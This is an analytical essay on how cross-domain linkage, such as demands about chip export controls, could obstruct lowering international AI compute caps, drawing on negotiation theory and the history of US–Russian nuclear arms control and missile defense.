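# Cross-domain linkage as an obstacle to deeper AI compute caps

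## What a compute cap limits, and how linkage can make or break an agreement

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that a state or company may use to train an AI system, or may hold. Researchers have proposed such caps to help governments slow or halt the development of AI they judge too dangerous, modeled on treaties that limit missiles and warheads. Linkage is a much older practice in which a government makes its agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another.

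Suppose two states have accepted a limit on AI training. Some years later, one proposes lowering it, and the other refuses to discuss this until the first loosens its export controls on AI chips (national rules that require a license to sell such chips abroad, or forbid the sale). This demand could block the reduction, or it could give the two sides something to trade and allow a reduction that would have failed on its own.

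As of December 2026, no governments appear to have agreed to a compute cap, so any conclusion about how linkage would affect one is an inference. The evidence comes from nuclear history, US–Chinese dealings over chips and AI, and published proposals. The most important nuclear case is Russia's refusal, after the New START treaty of 2010, to make further cuts unless a deal also covered missile defense and precision conventional weapons.

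### What a cap counts

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures with nearly identical abbreviations. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of calculations that go into a training run, while FLOPS is the number of calculations a chip or cluster of chips can perform per second. The difference is like that between the distance a car has covered and its speed.

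Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in detail why an agreement might limit compute rather than capabilities in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence, before training, what a new model will be able to do, whereas a developer can estimate how many operations the training will take. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Compute has also tracked progress, with the amount used to train the top models growing about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

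The size of a training run is only a rough proxy for risk. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it is only sometimes a proxy, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training (further training of an existing model) or inference (running a finished one).

Article IV of the draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training at 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² FLOP and the relevant cap would need advance reporting, approval and monitoring, while runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Scher and colleagues call these figures best guesses that negotiators would have to revisit.

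The draft measures hardware in H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025 and, at full capacity, reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. They would need a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach the main ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Frontier models had already passed that threshold when the draft appeared, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The draft limits post-training separately because between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released them openly. A treaty can't recall those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

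### Runs, chips and later reductions

A limit on training runs caps a total amount of computation, so a state with an enormous stock of chips can comply by using them for something else, such as running the models it already has. A limit on chips instead caps how fast a state could compute if it chose to.

Scher and colleagues use a chip limit to protect the run limit. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility, because a forbidden run would take years on anything smaller. Neither article caps how many chips a state may own inside those facilities. The two kinds of limit also call for different checks. Scher and Thiergart separate the task of finding chips from the task of showing that known chips are not carrying out a large run. They warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run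 that no single site could.

The missing ceiling matters a good deal for linkage. At full rated speed, a data center with 100,000 H100s performs 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. A state that expelled inspectors could therefore exceed the limit the same day, and its stock of chips would determine how far it exceeded the limit within a month. Arms controllers call it breakout when a state leaves or cheats on an agreement and builds up faster than the other side can respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that letting chips exist makes breakout too quick. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the supply chain. A state asked to accept a lower limit on runs therefore has a sound reason to ask how many chips each side holds, and export controls directly affect that number.

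Deepening a cap means lowering it in a later round, as successive treaties lowered nuclear ceilings. A compute cap, more than a warhead ceiling, also loosens by itself. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. After two years, an unchanged limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that would have needed 9×10²⁴ at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 3.3×10²³ after one year and 1.1×10²³ after two. In a little over four years it would reach 10²², the level at which the draft only begins monitoring. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly a sevenfold saving by itself. The draft tries to stop this drift by restricting research on algorithms. To the extent that those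 restrictions fail, governments would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent the permitted capability from rising.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could regularly revise the threshold using capability tests. When a model matches an earlier one on less compute, the limit would move down. This leaves open who can make the new threshold binding. In the European Union, the Commission can update the thresholds in the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament, but no comparable body has authority over two rival powers. Under Article III of the draft treaty, the head of its technical body may change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the Council begins with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Each government can therefore withhold an approval that the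 other may want badly. Negotiating the first cap creates one opportunity for linkage, and each later reduction creates another.

### Why governments tie issues together

Linkage often fits the suspicious explanation that countries use it for leverage. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their time looked like attempts by countries with an advantage in one area to extend it to others. They also offered a second rationale, drawn from the economics of exchange. Suppose each of two countries wants something that would benefit it greatly and harm the other slightly. Each would refuse the other's proposal on its own, but both gain if they exchange the two concessions.

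*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) describes how President Nixon used linkage as leverage over Japan. Between 1969 and 1972 he got Japan to restrain its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Textile makers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to American industry, and Washington had similar leverage over their governments, but Nixon refused to link the issues in those cases. Leaders do not always use the leverage they have. Musgrave also assumes a hierarchy in which the stronger state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which fits Washington's dealings with its Cold War allies much better than it would fit a negotiation between the United States and China.

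The linkage between Okinawa and textiles was tactical, because only the bargain connected them. Linkage is substantive when the issues affect each other, as missile defense affects the value of missiles. *Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980) uses both terms, citing an earlier essay by the political scientist Kenneth Oye. One of its examples is a 1970s plan to stabilize commodity prices. On one reading that Haas reports, the plan bundled many commodities purely to hold together a mixed coalition of developing countries.

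Haas thought that knowledge had a lot to do with how issues come to belong together. He asked of any negotiation, among other things, whether all the parties were moving toward a core concept that covered the formerly separate items. For compute, that concept might be the total capacity each side could use to train a dangerous model. If both governments think in those terms, a demand about chips is part of the subject. If one of them regards its chip controls as solely its own security policy, the same demand will look like extortion to that government, whatever engineers think of the connection.

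### A trade that works

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or benefit one side at the other's expense.

Invented numbers make this easier to follow. Call the two states A and B, and score no deal as zero.

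- A lower compute cap is worth +3 to A and −1 to B. B refuses it.
- Chip sales from A to B are worth −1 to A and +3 to B. A refuses them.
- The two together give A 3 − 1 = +2 and B −1 + 3 = +2.

The proposals pass only as a package. A could in principle have won B's consent to the lower cap by offering anything that B values at more than 1 and that A would lose less than 3 by providing. Chip sales, which A happens to control, are one such concession.

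The concessions can be partial. In one of Musgrave's examples, a legislature wants policy at 1 on each of two issues, a foreign government wants 0 on each, and policy now stands at 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. Moving the first issue to 0.5 hurts the legislature, and moving the second to 0.5 hurts the foreign government, so each change would be blocked on its own. Moving both together reduces each party's straight-line distance from its ideal from about 0.79 to 0.71. This result depends on how the model measures losses, since it treats one large loss as worse than two medium ones. Two states that weighed losses this way might trade a modest cut in the cap for a modest loosening of chip controls, even if neither would consider a full concession.

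B's demand for chips is fair only if the lower cap would leave B worse off. In *Linkages*, Leebron (2002) reports Oye's distinction between exchange and extortion. A linked demand is extortion if the party making it would be better off cooperating on the first issue anyway. If the lower cap were secretly worth +1 to B, say because B also fears what larger models might do, then B would be demanding chips for a step it already wanted to take. A cannot see B's true payoffs, and B has good reason to exaggerate the harm the cap would do it. Leebron notes that the distinction also depends on the starting point. If the controls are the baseline, lifting them is a favor to B. But B may remember buying the chips freely and see lifting the controls as restitution.

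A more serious weakness in the example is that it adds the scores as though the issues were independent, when the case for calling this linkage substantive is that they affect each other. Once a verified cap keeps B from using the chips in the largest runs, A should lose less by selling them, and B should gain less by buying them. The package still works as long as B values the chips at more than 1 under the lower cap. A very tight cap could push their value below that, in which case the chips would no longer compensate B for accepting the cap A proposed.

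Linkage also affects whether states comply with an agreement once they have made it. No court can compel them, so each complies largely because the other would otherwise stop. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that when issues are separable, linking them lets governments use spare enforcement power from one on the other. If B values the chip supply far more than is needed to keep it honest about chips, A's threat to cut off that supply can also help keep B honest about training. The effect is stronger when the issues are substitutes, meaning that losing both hurts more than the two separate losses combined, and it reverses when they are complements, because a state that has lost one has less to lose in the other. A compute deal might have elements of both. B needs imported chips most when A's training is unlimited, so the cap and the chip supply look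 like substitutes for B. They look more like complements for A, because selling chips is safer while the cap holds.

The effects of linkage are harder to work out with more than two countries. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* models countries that decide before negotiating whether to link issues. It finds that linkage can draw more countries into the agreement on which all are tempted to free-ride, but drive some out of the agreement used as the inducement.

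### A third issue that sinks the package

Suppose B also asks for limits on military AI. A leads in military AI and relies on it, so the limits are worth −6 to A. They are worth only +1 to B.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cap | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Chip sales | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Cap and chips | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Military AI limits | −6 | +1 | −5 |
| All three | −4 | +3 | −1 |

A now refuses, and B cannot pay enough to change that. B gains 3 from the full package and so could pay at most 3, while A needs more than 4. No side payment can make a package worthwhile for both states if their scores sum to a negative number. (Adding scores across states assumes that both value the thing paid equally, which is generous.) Had the military limits lowered A's score by only 4, the totals would have been −2 and +3, and a payment from B worth between 2 and 3 would have closed the deal. A deal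 can therefore include an issue that one side hates, unless that issue destroys more value than the rest of the package creates.

The obvious remedy is to drop the third issue, the limits on A's military AI. B's total would fall by 1 point to +2, so if the demand was a bargaining move, B should abandon it once convinced that A will not yield. But suppose the demand is substantive: the lower cap reduces B's total by 1 point when A's military AI is limited and by 4 when it is not, because B would then be giving up the large models it was counting on to offset A's advantage. The cap and chips alone would now leave B with −4 + 3 = −1, so B's refusal would not be a bluff. The full package still leaves A at −4. A deal is possible only if A adds something to the smaller package that B values at more than 1 point and that lowers A's total by less than 2.

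A cannot easily tell these two versions of B apart, because both say that the issues are inseparable. If A holds firm and B's demand is substantive, A loses a reduction that a modest extra concession could have secured. If A concedes and B was bluffing, B learns to bring a new demand to the next round, which will come soon because the cap needs frequent lowering.

Adding another subject complicates a negotiation even when the linkage is worthwhile overall. Leebron points out that linkage raises questions neither subject would raise alone, because the parties must agree on which parts of the second subject belong in the deal. If that subject were chips, they would have to decide which chip models to include, whether to include chipmaking tools, and how to treat customers who rent computing remotely instead of buying it. Sebenius similarly warned of unforeseen connections between issues, transaction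 costs, and the large amount of information that a larger bargain requires.

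## Missile defense and Russia's refusal of deeper nuclear cuts

State B in the invented bargain insisted that two issues were inseparable, and A could not tell whether B meant it. American officials have faced a similar puzzle with Russia. After signing New START in 2010, Russia refused to go below the treaty's nuclear ceilings as long as the United States could build unlimited missile interceptors. American officials replied that their defenses were far too small to threaten Russia's deterrent. Both sides could be right, because the Americans were mostly talking about the interceptors they had, and the Russians about the ones they might face later.

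Nuclear deterrence between the two countries depends on retaliation. Each tries to keep enough weapons to do terrible damage even after the other has struck first. A missile defense that could not stop a full-scale attack might still cope with disorganized retaliation from the few weapons that survived a first strike.

### Why defenses matter more as arsenals shrink

A simple formula captures the effect:

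R = sN − I/m

N is the number of warheads a state has deployed, and s is the share of them that survives a first strike. I is the number of interceptors on the other side, and m is how many of these the defender spends for each warhead it destroys. R is then the number of warheads that get through in retaliation. (It can't fall below zero.)

Suppose a tenth of the warheads survive and the defender uses four interceptors for each one it destroys, so s = 0.1 and m = 4. Then 44 interceptors stop 11 warheads, and 400 stop 100. These values of s and m are illustrative, not estimates of how Russian forces or American interceptors would perform.

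| Deployed warheads | Survivors of a first strike | Share stopped by 44 interceptors | Share stopped by 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 155 | 7% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11% | 100% |
| 300 | 30 | 37% | 100% |

The smaller defense stops 11 warheads in every row, but they make up a larger share of the retaliation as the arsenal shrinks. That share is I/(msN), so halving the arsenal doubles it. The number of interceptors needed for a complete defense, msN, falls from 620 at 1,550 warheads to 400 at 1,000 and 120 at 300.

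If a state facing 400 interceptors cut its arsenal from 1,550 warheads to 1,000, it would have 55 fewer surviving warheads, the same loss as if the other side had no defenses. It could still retaliate with the remaining 100 if there were no defenses, but the interceptors would stop all of them. Before the cut, 55 would have got through.

The state could also build more warheads. If the other side went from 44 interceptors to 400, the state would need 2,440 deployed warheads to get as many through as before, which is 890 more than New START allowed. Each new interceptor requires 1/(sm), or 2.5, extra warheads. Protecting the existing warheads well enough to raise s from 0.10 to about 0.16 would have the same effect as adding the 890. Anything that lowers s increases the number of warheads needed, which is one reason Russia also objects to precision conventional weapons.

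Defenses may also make a crisis more dangerous. In the May 2011 article *Nuclear Reductions After New START*, the Russian arms control researchers Diakov, Miasnikov and Kadyshev argued that because defenses work much better against a limited attack, both sides would be tempted to strike first with everything they had. The illustrative numbers support their argument. A state that fired all 1,550 warheads before it was attacked would lose 100 of them, or about 6%, to 400 interceptors. If it waited, it would lose 90% of its warheads to the first strike and then 65% of the rest to the interceptors.

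The formula leaves out a good deal, and most of the omissions flatter the defense:

- Missiles can release decoys. If each warhead travels with four that the defender cannot tell from the real thing, 400 interceptors will engage 100 objects, of which only about 20 are warheads.
- Interceptors miss. If each has an even chance of hitting, independently of the others, four shots at one warhead will all fail one time in sixteen. The 400 interceptors that stop everything in the table would then let about six warheads through, enough to destroy several cities.
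- A retaliating state can attack the defender's radars, or use bombers and cruise missiles that interceptors built for ballistic missiles would not stop.
- The formula gives no clue to how many arriving warheads are enough to deter, which is a judgment about the other government's fears.

These omissions help the American argument. But Russian planners still have to estimate how well decoys would fool sensors that the United States has not yet built, and their estimates are rarely optimistic.

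Compute caps could have a similar property. A hidden cluster able to perform 10²³ operations in a year would add 10% to the compute a cheating state could legally use in one run if the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, but would double it if the cap were 10²³. This is only an inference from arithmetic, but it suggests that whatever an agreement doesn't limit or detect will matter more as the cap falls.

### START II and the ABM Treaty

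In 2000, Russia for the first time made a deep nuclear cut formally conditional on limits to missile defense. START II, signed in January 1993, would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and eliminated land-based missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. As Nikita Perfilyev recounts in a history of these negotiations, the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, made ratification of START II conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited national missile defenses. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty on June 13, 2002. Moscow then announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which never entered into force.

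START II was in trouble in Russia even apart from American missile defense, as *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) makes clear. It banned the missiles that made up the bulk of Russia's nuclear forces, while the American force relied much more on submarines and would have suffered less. Russian critics attacked the treaty heavily, and Semenov thinks it might have impaired Russia's ability to strike back. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty therefore gave Moscow a respectable reason to abandon a treaty that many Russians disliked.

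Russia also later accepted a lower number without any limit on defenses. Twenty days before the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Putin and President George W. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which required each side to reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012. This suggests that Russia did not object to lower numbers as such.

The terms help to explain why it did not. The Moscow Treaty had no verification procedures of its own, did not require either side to dismantle warheads, and let each arrange its forces as it liked. Russia could keep the missiles that START II would have taken away, and either government could put warheads back on its missiles if circumstances changed. The United States was better placed to do this because its missiles had more spare room, and Russian officials complained about it for years. The restructuring that Russia had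 refused without the ABM Treaty was expensive and hard to undo. This fits a substantive linkage better than a bluff, though Russia's dislike of START II makes it hard to tell the two apart.

The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty also gave Russia a reason not to extend START I, the 1991 treaty still used for verification, when it neared expiry in 2009. According to Semenov, Russia's chief negotiator, Anatoly Antonov, later explained that START I was directly linked to the ABM Treaty, which was no longer in force. Antonov also thought START I's ceilings were out of date, and the Russian military resented its intrusive inspections and restrictions on mobile missiles.

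### What New START said about defenses

Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed in April 2009 to negotiate a replacement for START and to discuss missile defense in a separate forum. Putin, then prime minister, said in May that Russia would of course link missile defense with strategic offensive arms, but Sergey Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said that spring that the subject would not be a showstopper for the new treaty. Perfilyev predicted at the time that Russia would not let missile defense block an agreement but would probably use it as a bargaining chip, which was about right. By July, the presidents had agreed that the treaty would mention the relationship between offensive and defensive arms.

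They signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) sets out its ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, with each heavy bomber counting as one;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not.

None of these ceilings covered missile defenses. The treaty dealt with those in a sentence of its preamble and one paragraph of Article V.

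The preamble recognized that offensive and defensive arms are interrelated, and that this relationship would become more important as the two sides reduced their nuclear arms. It also said that "current strategic defensive arms do not undermine the viability and effectiveness" of either side's offensive forces. Russia thus had American agreement to the first point, which the formula implies, and the United States had Russian agreement that existing American defenses did not undermine Russia's offensive forces.

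Article V barred both sides from converting launchers for long-range missiles into launchers for interceptors, or the reverse. The United States had already converted five missile silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to hold interceptors, and Russian negotiators feared a breakout in which it quickly put offensive missiles back into silos like these. They wanted the conversion reversed, or at least the five silos counted under the ceilings. The Americans refused both, but promised not to convert any more if Russia would leave those five out of the count.

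The ban on conversions was a formal concession that barely constrained the United States. General Jim Jones, Obama's national security adviser, called it a "limit in theory, but not in reality." The Missile Defense Agency had no plans for further conversions and found it cheaper to build a new field of interceptor silos, which the treaty allowed. Interceptors fired from the existing missile fields in the middle of the country would also have dropped debris on American territory. The ban also helped Washington by removing any reason for Russian inspectors to visit interceptor silos.

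Russia obtained a smaller protection in the rules on telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. American senators wanted the two sides to keep exchanging this data. Semenov counts it as a Russian success that the treaty allowed too few exchanges to help the United States improve its missile defenses.

At the signing, each government issued a unilateral statement on what the negotiators could not settle. Russia declared that the treaty could be viable only if the United States did not expand or improve its missile defenses. It said that an increase that threatened its strategic forces would be one of the exceptional circumstances that allow a party to withdraw. The United States said that its defenses were not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia, and that it would keep improving and deploying them against limited attacks and regional threats.

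Neither statement was binding, and Senator Richard Lugar described them as "in essence editorial opinions." Russia gained no veto, and the United States could expand its defenses without consulting it. Russia could decide for itself whether an expansion justified leaving the treaty. The two sides' positions moved further apart during ratification. Diakov and colleagues point out that the US Senate's resolution denied that the preamble restricted American plans, while Russia's ratification law stressed the preamble's importance and spelled out the right to withdraw.

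This arrangement worked because the disagreement did not yet matter much. At 1,550 warheads, and with American defenses as they stood in 2010, both governments could accept that Russia's deterrent was safe. Because the preamble referred only to "current" defenses, they could sign without agreeing about future ones. But a follow-on treaty would have to combine fewer warheads with whatever defenses the United States had built by then, and the same preamble gave Russia its argument for refusing one.

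Russia never carried out the threat in its unilateral statement. Although American missile defense work continued, Russia finished its reductions by the February 2018 deadline and agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. The dispute prevented deeper cuts but did not end the existing limits. If a compute cap followed this pattern, a first agreement might survive an open dispute about chips that kept the parties from lowering the cap. The comparison is imperfect because better algorithms would make an unchanged compute cap less effective, while the nuclear limits kept most of their value as long as both sides observed them.

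### The American case and the Russian reply

In the years after New START, Russia turned down deeper nuclear cuts. NATO and Russia agreed in November 2010 to hold talks on missile defense cooperation, but the talks did not resolve their dispute. In Berlin in June 2013, Obama offered to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, to a little over 1,000 on each side, but the offer led to no agreement.

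The United States argued against the linkage by saying that its defenses could not threaten Russia's deterrent and were meant only to stop a few missiles from a country with a small arsenal. The illustrative numbers strongly support this argument if the defense has 44 interceptors. Russia could retaliate with 144 warheads under New START and with 89 under a ceiling of 1,000. It is hard to believe that a government that felt safe with 144 would feel unsafe with 89.

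Diakov and colleagues wrote that the Russian military worried partly about the known capabilities of American defenses but even more about their further development. The Obama administration planned to have a system by 2020 that could intercept intercontinental missiles. American sources said it would work best against individual missiles, but Russia's official view was that the United States would eventually improve such a system enough to threaten Russia's deterrent.

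This reply has some force, because New START capped N for a decade but put no ceiling on I. Russia would have had to judge American intentions over the whole life of a follow-on treaty, including those of future presidents.

Russia's position also has weaknesses. Interceptors take years to build and test, and ground sites are hard to hide, so Russia could see a buildup and withdraw from the treaty in time to return stored warheads to its missiles. This works only if Russia has stored warheads and missiles with room for them, and a treaty that made cuts hard to reverse would remove this option. Russia's position makes most sense as an objection to deep, irreversible cuts combined with unlimited defenses. If a cut is easy to reverse, Russia needs less protection against future defenses, but the cut is also worth less to the other side.

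A numerical limit on interceptors might have met the Russian objection while leaving the United States enough for its declared purpose. In the illustrative case, a defense capped at 100 interceptors would stop 25 of Russia's 100 surviving warheads at the 1,000 level, while a defense of 400 would stop all of them. American politics made such a limit very difficult. The Obama administration repeatedly assured critics that New START contained no limits on missile defense, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, only six more than the required two-thirds. A treaty that capped interceptors would have had to win over some of the same senators.

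Missile defense was one of several demands, from both sides, that held up a follow-on treaty. The Senate's resolution required the administration to seek negotiations on tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms that New START did not cover. Diakov and colleagues put Russia's active stockpile of these at about 2,000 and the American one at about 500. Moscow valued them as compensation for its weaker conventional forces and would discuss them only together with missile defense and other subjects. Each side therefore wanted to add arms or technologies in which the other led. Diakov and colleagues considered missile defense the key issue, because a lack of progress on it would block talks on all the others. They may have been right that it had to come first, but settling it would still have left Washington asking for limits on tactical weapons, which Moscow had little reason to accept.

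### Golden Dome and the end of the treaty

The American case had always relied on the defenses being limited. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a defense, now named Golden Dome, against every form of missile attack, including attacks from "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries. Russia had argued since 2010 that the United States might one day want more than a limited defense, and the order made a broader defense official policy.

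The plans so far are more modest than the executive order. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said that it was giving priority to defending against attacks by "rogue" nations and decapitation strikes, which are surprise attacks on the country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), a first stage would connect existing systems by 2028, and a second would add new technologies, such as directed energy, by 2035. Guetlein has put the program's cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that fully carrying out the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty.

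Congress may not pay for even the smaller version on schedule. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that Republican-led appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill in November 2026. The appropriators warned that the program's success was threatened by its reliance on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a party pass spending without the other's votes.

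The space-based interceptor is the most contentious part of Golden Dome. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes these weapons as satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. The program could require thousands of them, and no such constellation exists yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Contracts for a full constellation would follow only if Guetlein's office judged it feasible.

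The retaliation formula needs adjusting for space-based interceptors. Satellites keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off, but a hit during launch destroys every warhead on the missile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 4,000 interceptors are in orbit, that one in 50 is within reach, and that the defender uses four on each missile. The 80 interceptors within reach can then stop 20 missiles. If each missile carries four warheads, that removes 80 of the 155 warheads that survived the first strike, slightly more than half. If only one interceptor in 200 is within reach, the same constellation stops 20 warheads. Russia cannot know today which of these fractions will be closer to the truth in 2035.

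Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could set off an arms race without providing the protection it promises. Even an ineffective defense could have this result, because Russia will size its forces to the defense it fears and may do so years before anyone learns whether the defense works.

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties had used it in 2021, so its limits would lapse on February 5, 2026, unless the United States and Russia made a new arrangement. On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* that the offer would not be viable if the United States took steps that upset the existing balance of deterrence, and that Putin named preparations to deploy interceptors in outer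 space as one such step.

Putin asked for less in 2025 than Russia had in 2010. In its unilateral statement in 2010, Russia had objected to any growth in American missile defenses. In his 2025 offer, Putin singled out space-based interceptors and did not insist on a signed agreement or even an American announcement. But he offered only to keep, for one year, a ceiling that both sides had already met, and nothing in the offer suggested that Russia would accept a similar condition for a lower ceiling.

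The White House press secretary said the proposal sounded "pretty good," but Washington never formally answered, and the treaty expired. Croucher (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century. Russia's foreign ministry at first said the country no longer considered itself bound. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov softened this position later in February, telling parliament that Russia's moratorium would remain in effect as long as the United States did not exceed the old limits. The condition, as The Moscow Times reported it in *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits if U.S. Does*, concerned numbers and did not mention interceptors. Neither side can easily check the other's compliance, because Russia rejected inspections in 2023 amid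 tensions over the war in Ukraine.

Missile defense was only one of several reasons there was no successor agreement. The United States wanted China included, and Moscow answered that Britain and France should join too. Trump had also said that arms control talks with Russia might have to wait until the war in Ukraine ended. That last linkage looks tactical, since the war does not change what a warhead ceiling does for either side. By 2026 there were so many conditions that settling any one of them might not have produced an agreement.

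The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They declared they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

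Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, lowered expectations further the next day. According to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), he said the summit might become a starting point but saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that he also said it would be rash to reduce the question of stability to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons have appeared.

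## Precision conventional strike and the widening of Russia's conditions

Precision conventional weapons could leave Russia with fewer warheads after an American first strike, and interceptors reduce how many of those would reach their targets. Russian planners fear that accurate non-nuclear missiles could destroy silos, mobile launchers or command posts. Russia's president would then have to accept the loss or be the first to use nuclear weapons.

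Precision conventional weapons lower s, the share of warheads that survives a first strike, in the retaliation formula R = sN − I/m. Suppose s falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the other side keeps 44 interceptors and uses four to destroy each warhead.

| Deployed warheads | Get through if s = 0.10 | Get through if s = 0.05 | Interceptors for a complete defense if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 144 | 66 | 310 |
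| 1,000 | 89 | 39 | 200 |
| 300 | 19 | 4 | 60 |

At 1,550 warheads, halving s would reduce Russia's retaliation by as much as adding 310 interceptors. It would also halve the number of interceptors needed for a complete defense, so at 300 warheads a country with 44 interceptors would be only 16 short. The American argument that 44 interceptors are too few to matter is therefore weaker if conventional weapons can lower s.

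Russian officials made this connection before New START. Miasnikov (2012), in *Strategic Conventional Weapons and Stability*, quotes Anatoly Antonov telling a NATO–Russia meeting in 2007 that missile defense and strategic offensive weapons could together deliver a disarming first strike. Antonov also linked missile defense directly to American plans for fast conventional strikes. Officials rarely describe the scenario explicitly, but Miasnikov believes they mean a conventional attack that weakens Russia's retaliation enough for interceptors to stop what remains.

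### Could conventional weapons disarm Russia?

A missile in a silo can be wrecked by shaking, even if the silo stays intact. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, estimated how close a buried conventional explosion must be to shake the missile as destructively as a nuclear blast would. The chance that one weapon succeeds is then

p = 1 − 0.5^((L/C)²)

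L is the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the missile in the silo. C measures accuracy as the distance from the target within which half of all shots land. For a Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, L is about 8.9 meters against the hardest Russian silos. The US government puts C below 3 meters for its precision weapons. With C at 3 meters, p is 99.8% for the Tomahawk and 92% for the JASSM, a smaller missile launched from aircraft. When Snyder chose every uncertain value to favor the silo, including a C of 4 meters, p fell to 80% for the Tomahawk and 59% for the JASSM.

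Because the formula squares L/C, the result depends heavily on accuracy. If jamming raised C to 10 meters, a Tomahawk's chance would drop to about 42%. In *Counterforce Capabilities of Conventional Strategic Arms*, Miasnikov (2013) calculated that an attacker would need two weapons for a 90% chance of disabling a silo if C were 3 meters, and 17 if C were 10 meters. These figures assume that one weapon landing within about 4.5 meters is enough to disable the silo.

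Disarming Russia would be much harder than destroying one silo. Tomahawks fly slower than sound, so a flight of 1,600 kilometers takes more than an hour, and air defenses may shoot some of them down. An article in the Moscow journal Russia in Global Affairs, written during Trump's first term, argued that Russia could not fail to detect an attack large enough to destroy much of its arsenal and would almost certainly respond with nuclear weapons. The argument is more convincing for ballistic missiles, whose launches satellites can detect, than for low-flying cruise missiles. Snyder thinks Russia might not reliably detect cruise missiles, though a large salvo would be harder to miss.

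Range is also in dispute. A 2009 study by Dennis Gormley found that Tomahawks with a range of 2,500 kilometers could reach only nine of Russia's 14 areas with land-based missiles. Miasnikov replied that Gormley had assumed the submarines would launch from 200 miles offshore, and that Russia could not count on detecting them closer to shore. But Snyder gives the current Tomahawk a range of only 1,600 kilometers, which makes silos deep inland harder to reach from the sea.

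Mobile launchers are harder targets than silos because the attacker has to find them first. The physicist James Acton said at a discussion summarized by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2013) that finding them would require a worldwide network of radar satellites, which the United States had repeatedly planned and canceled. Even the PIR Center (2020), a Russian research organization that takes the danger seriously, concluded that the United States could not carry out a successful strike against Russia's nuclear forces with its existing long-range conventional weapons.

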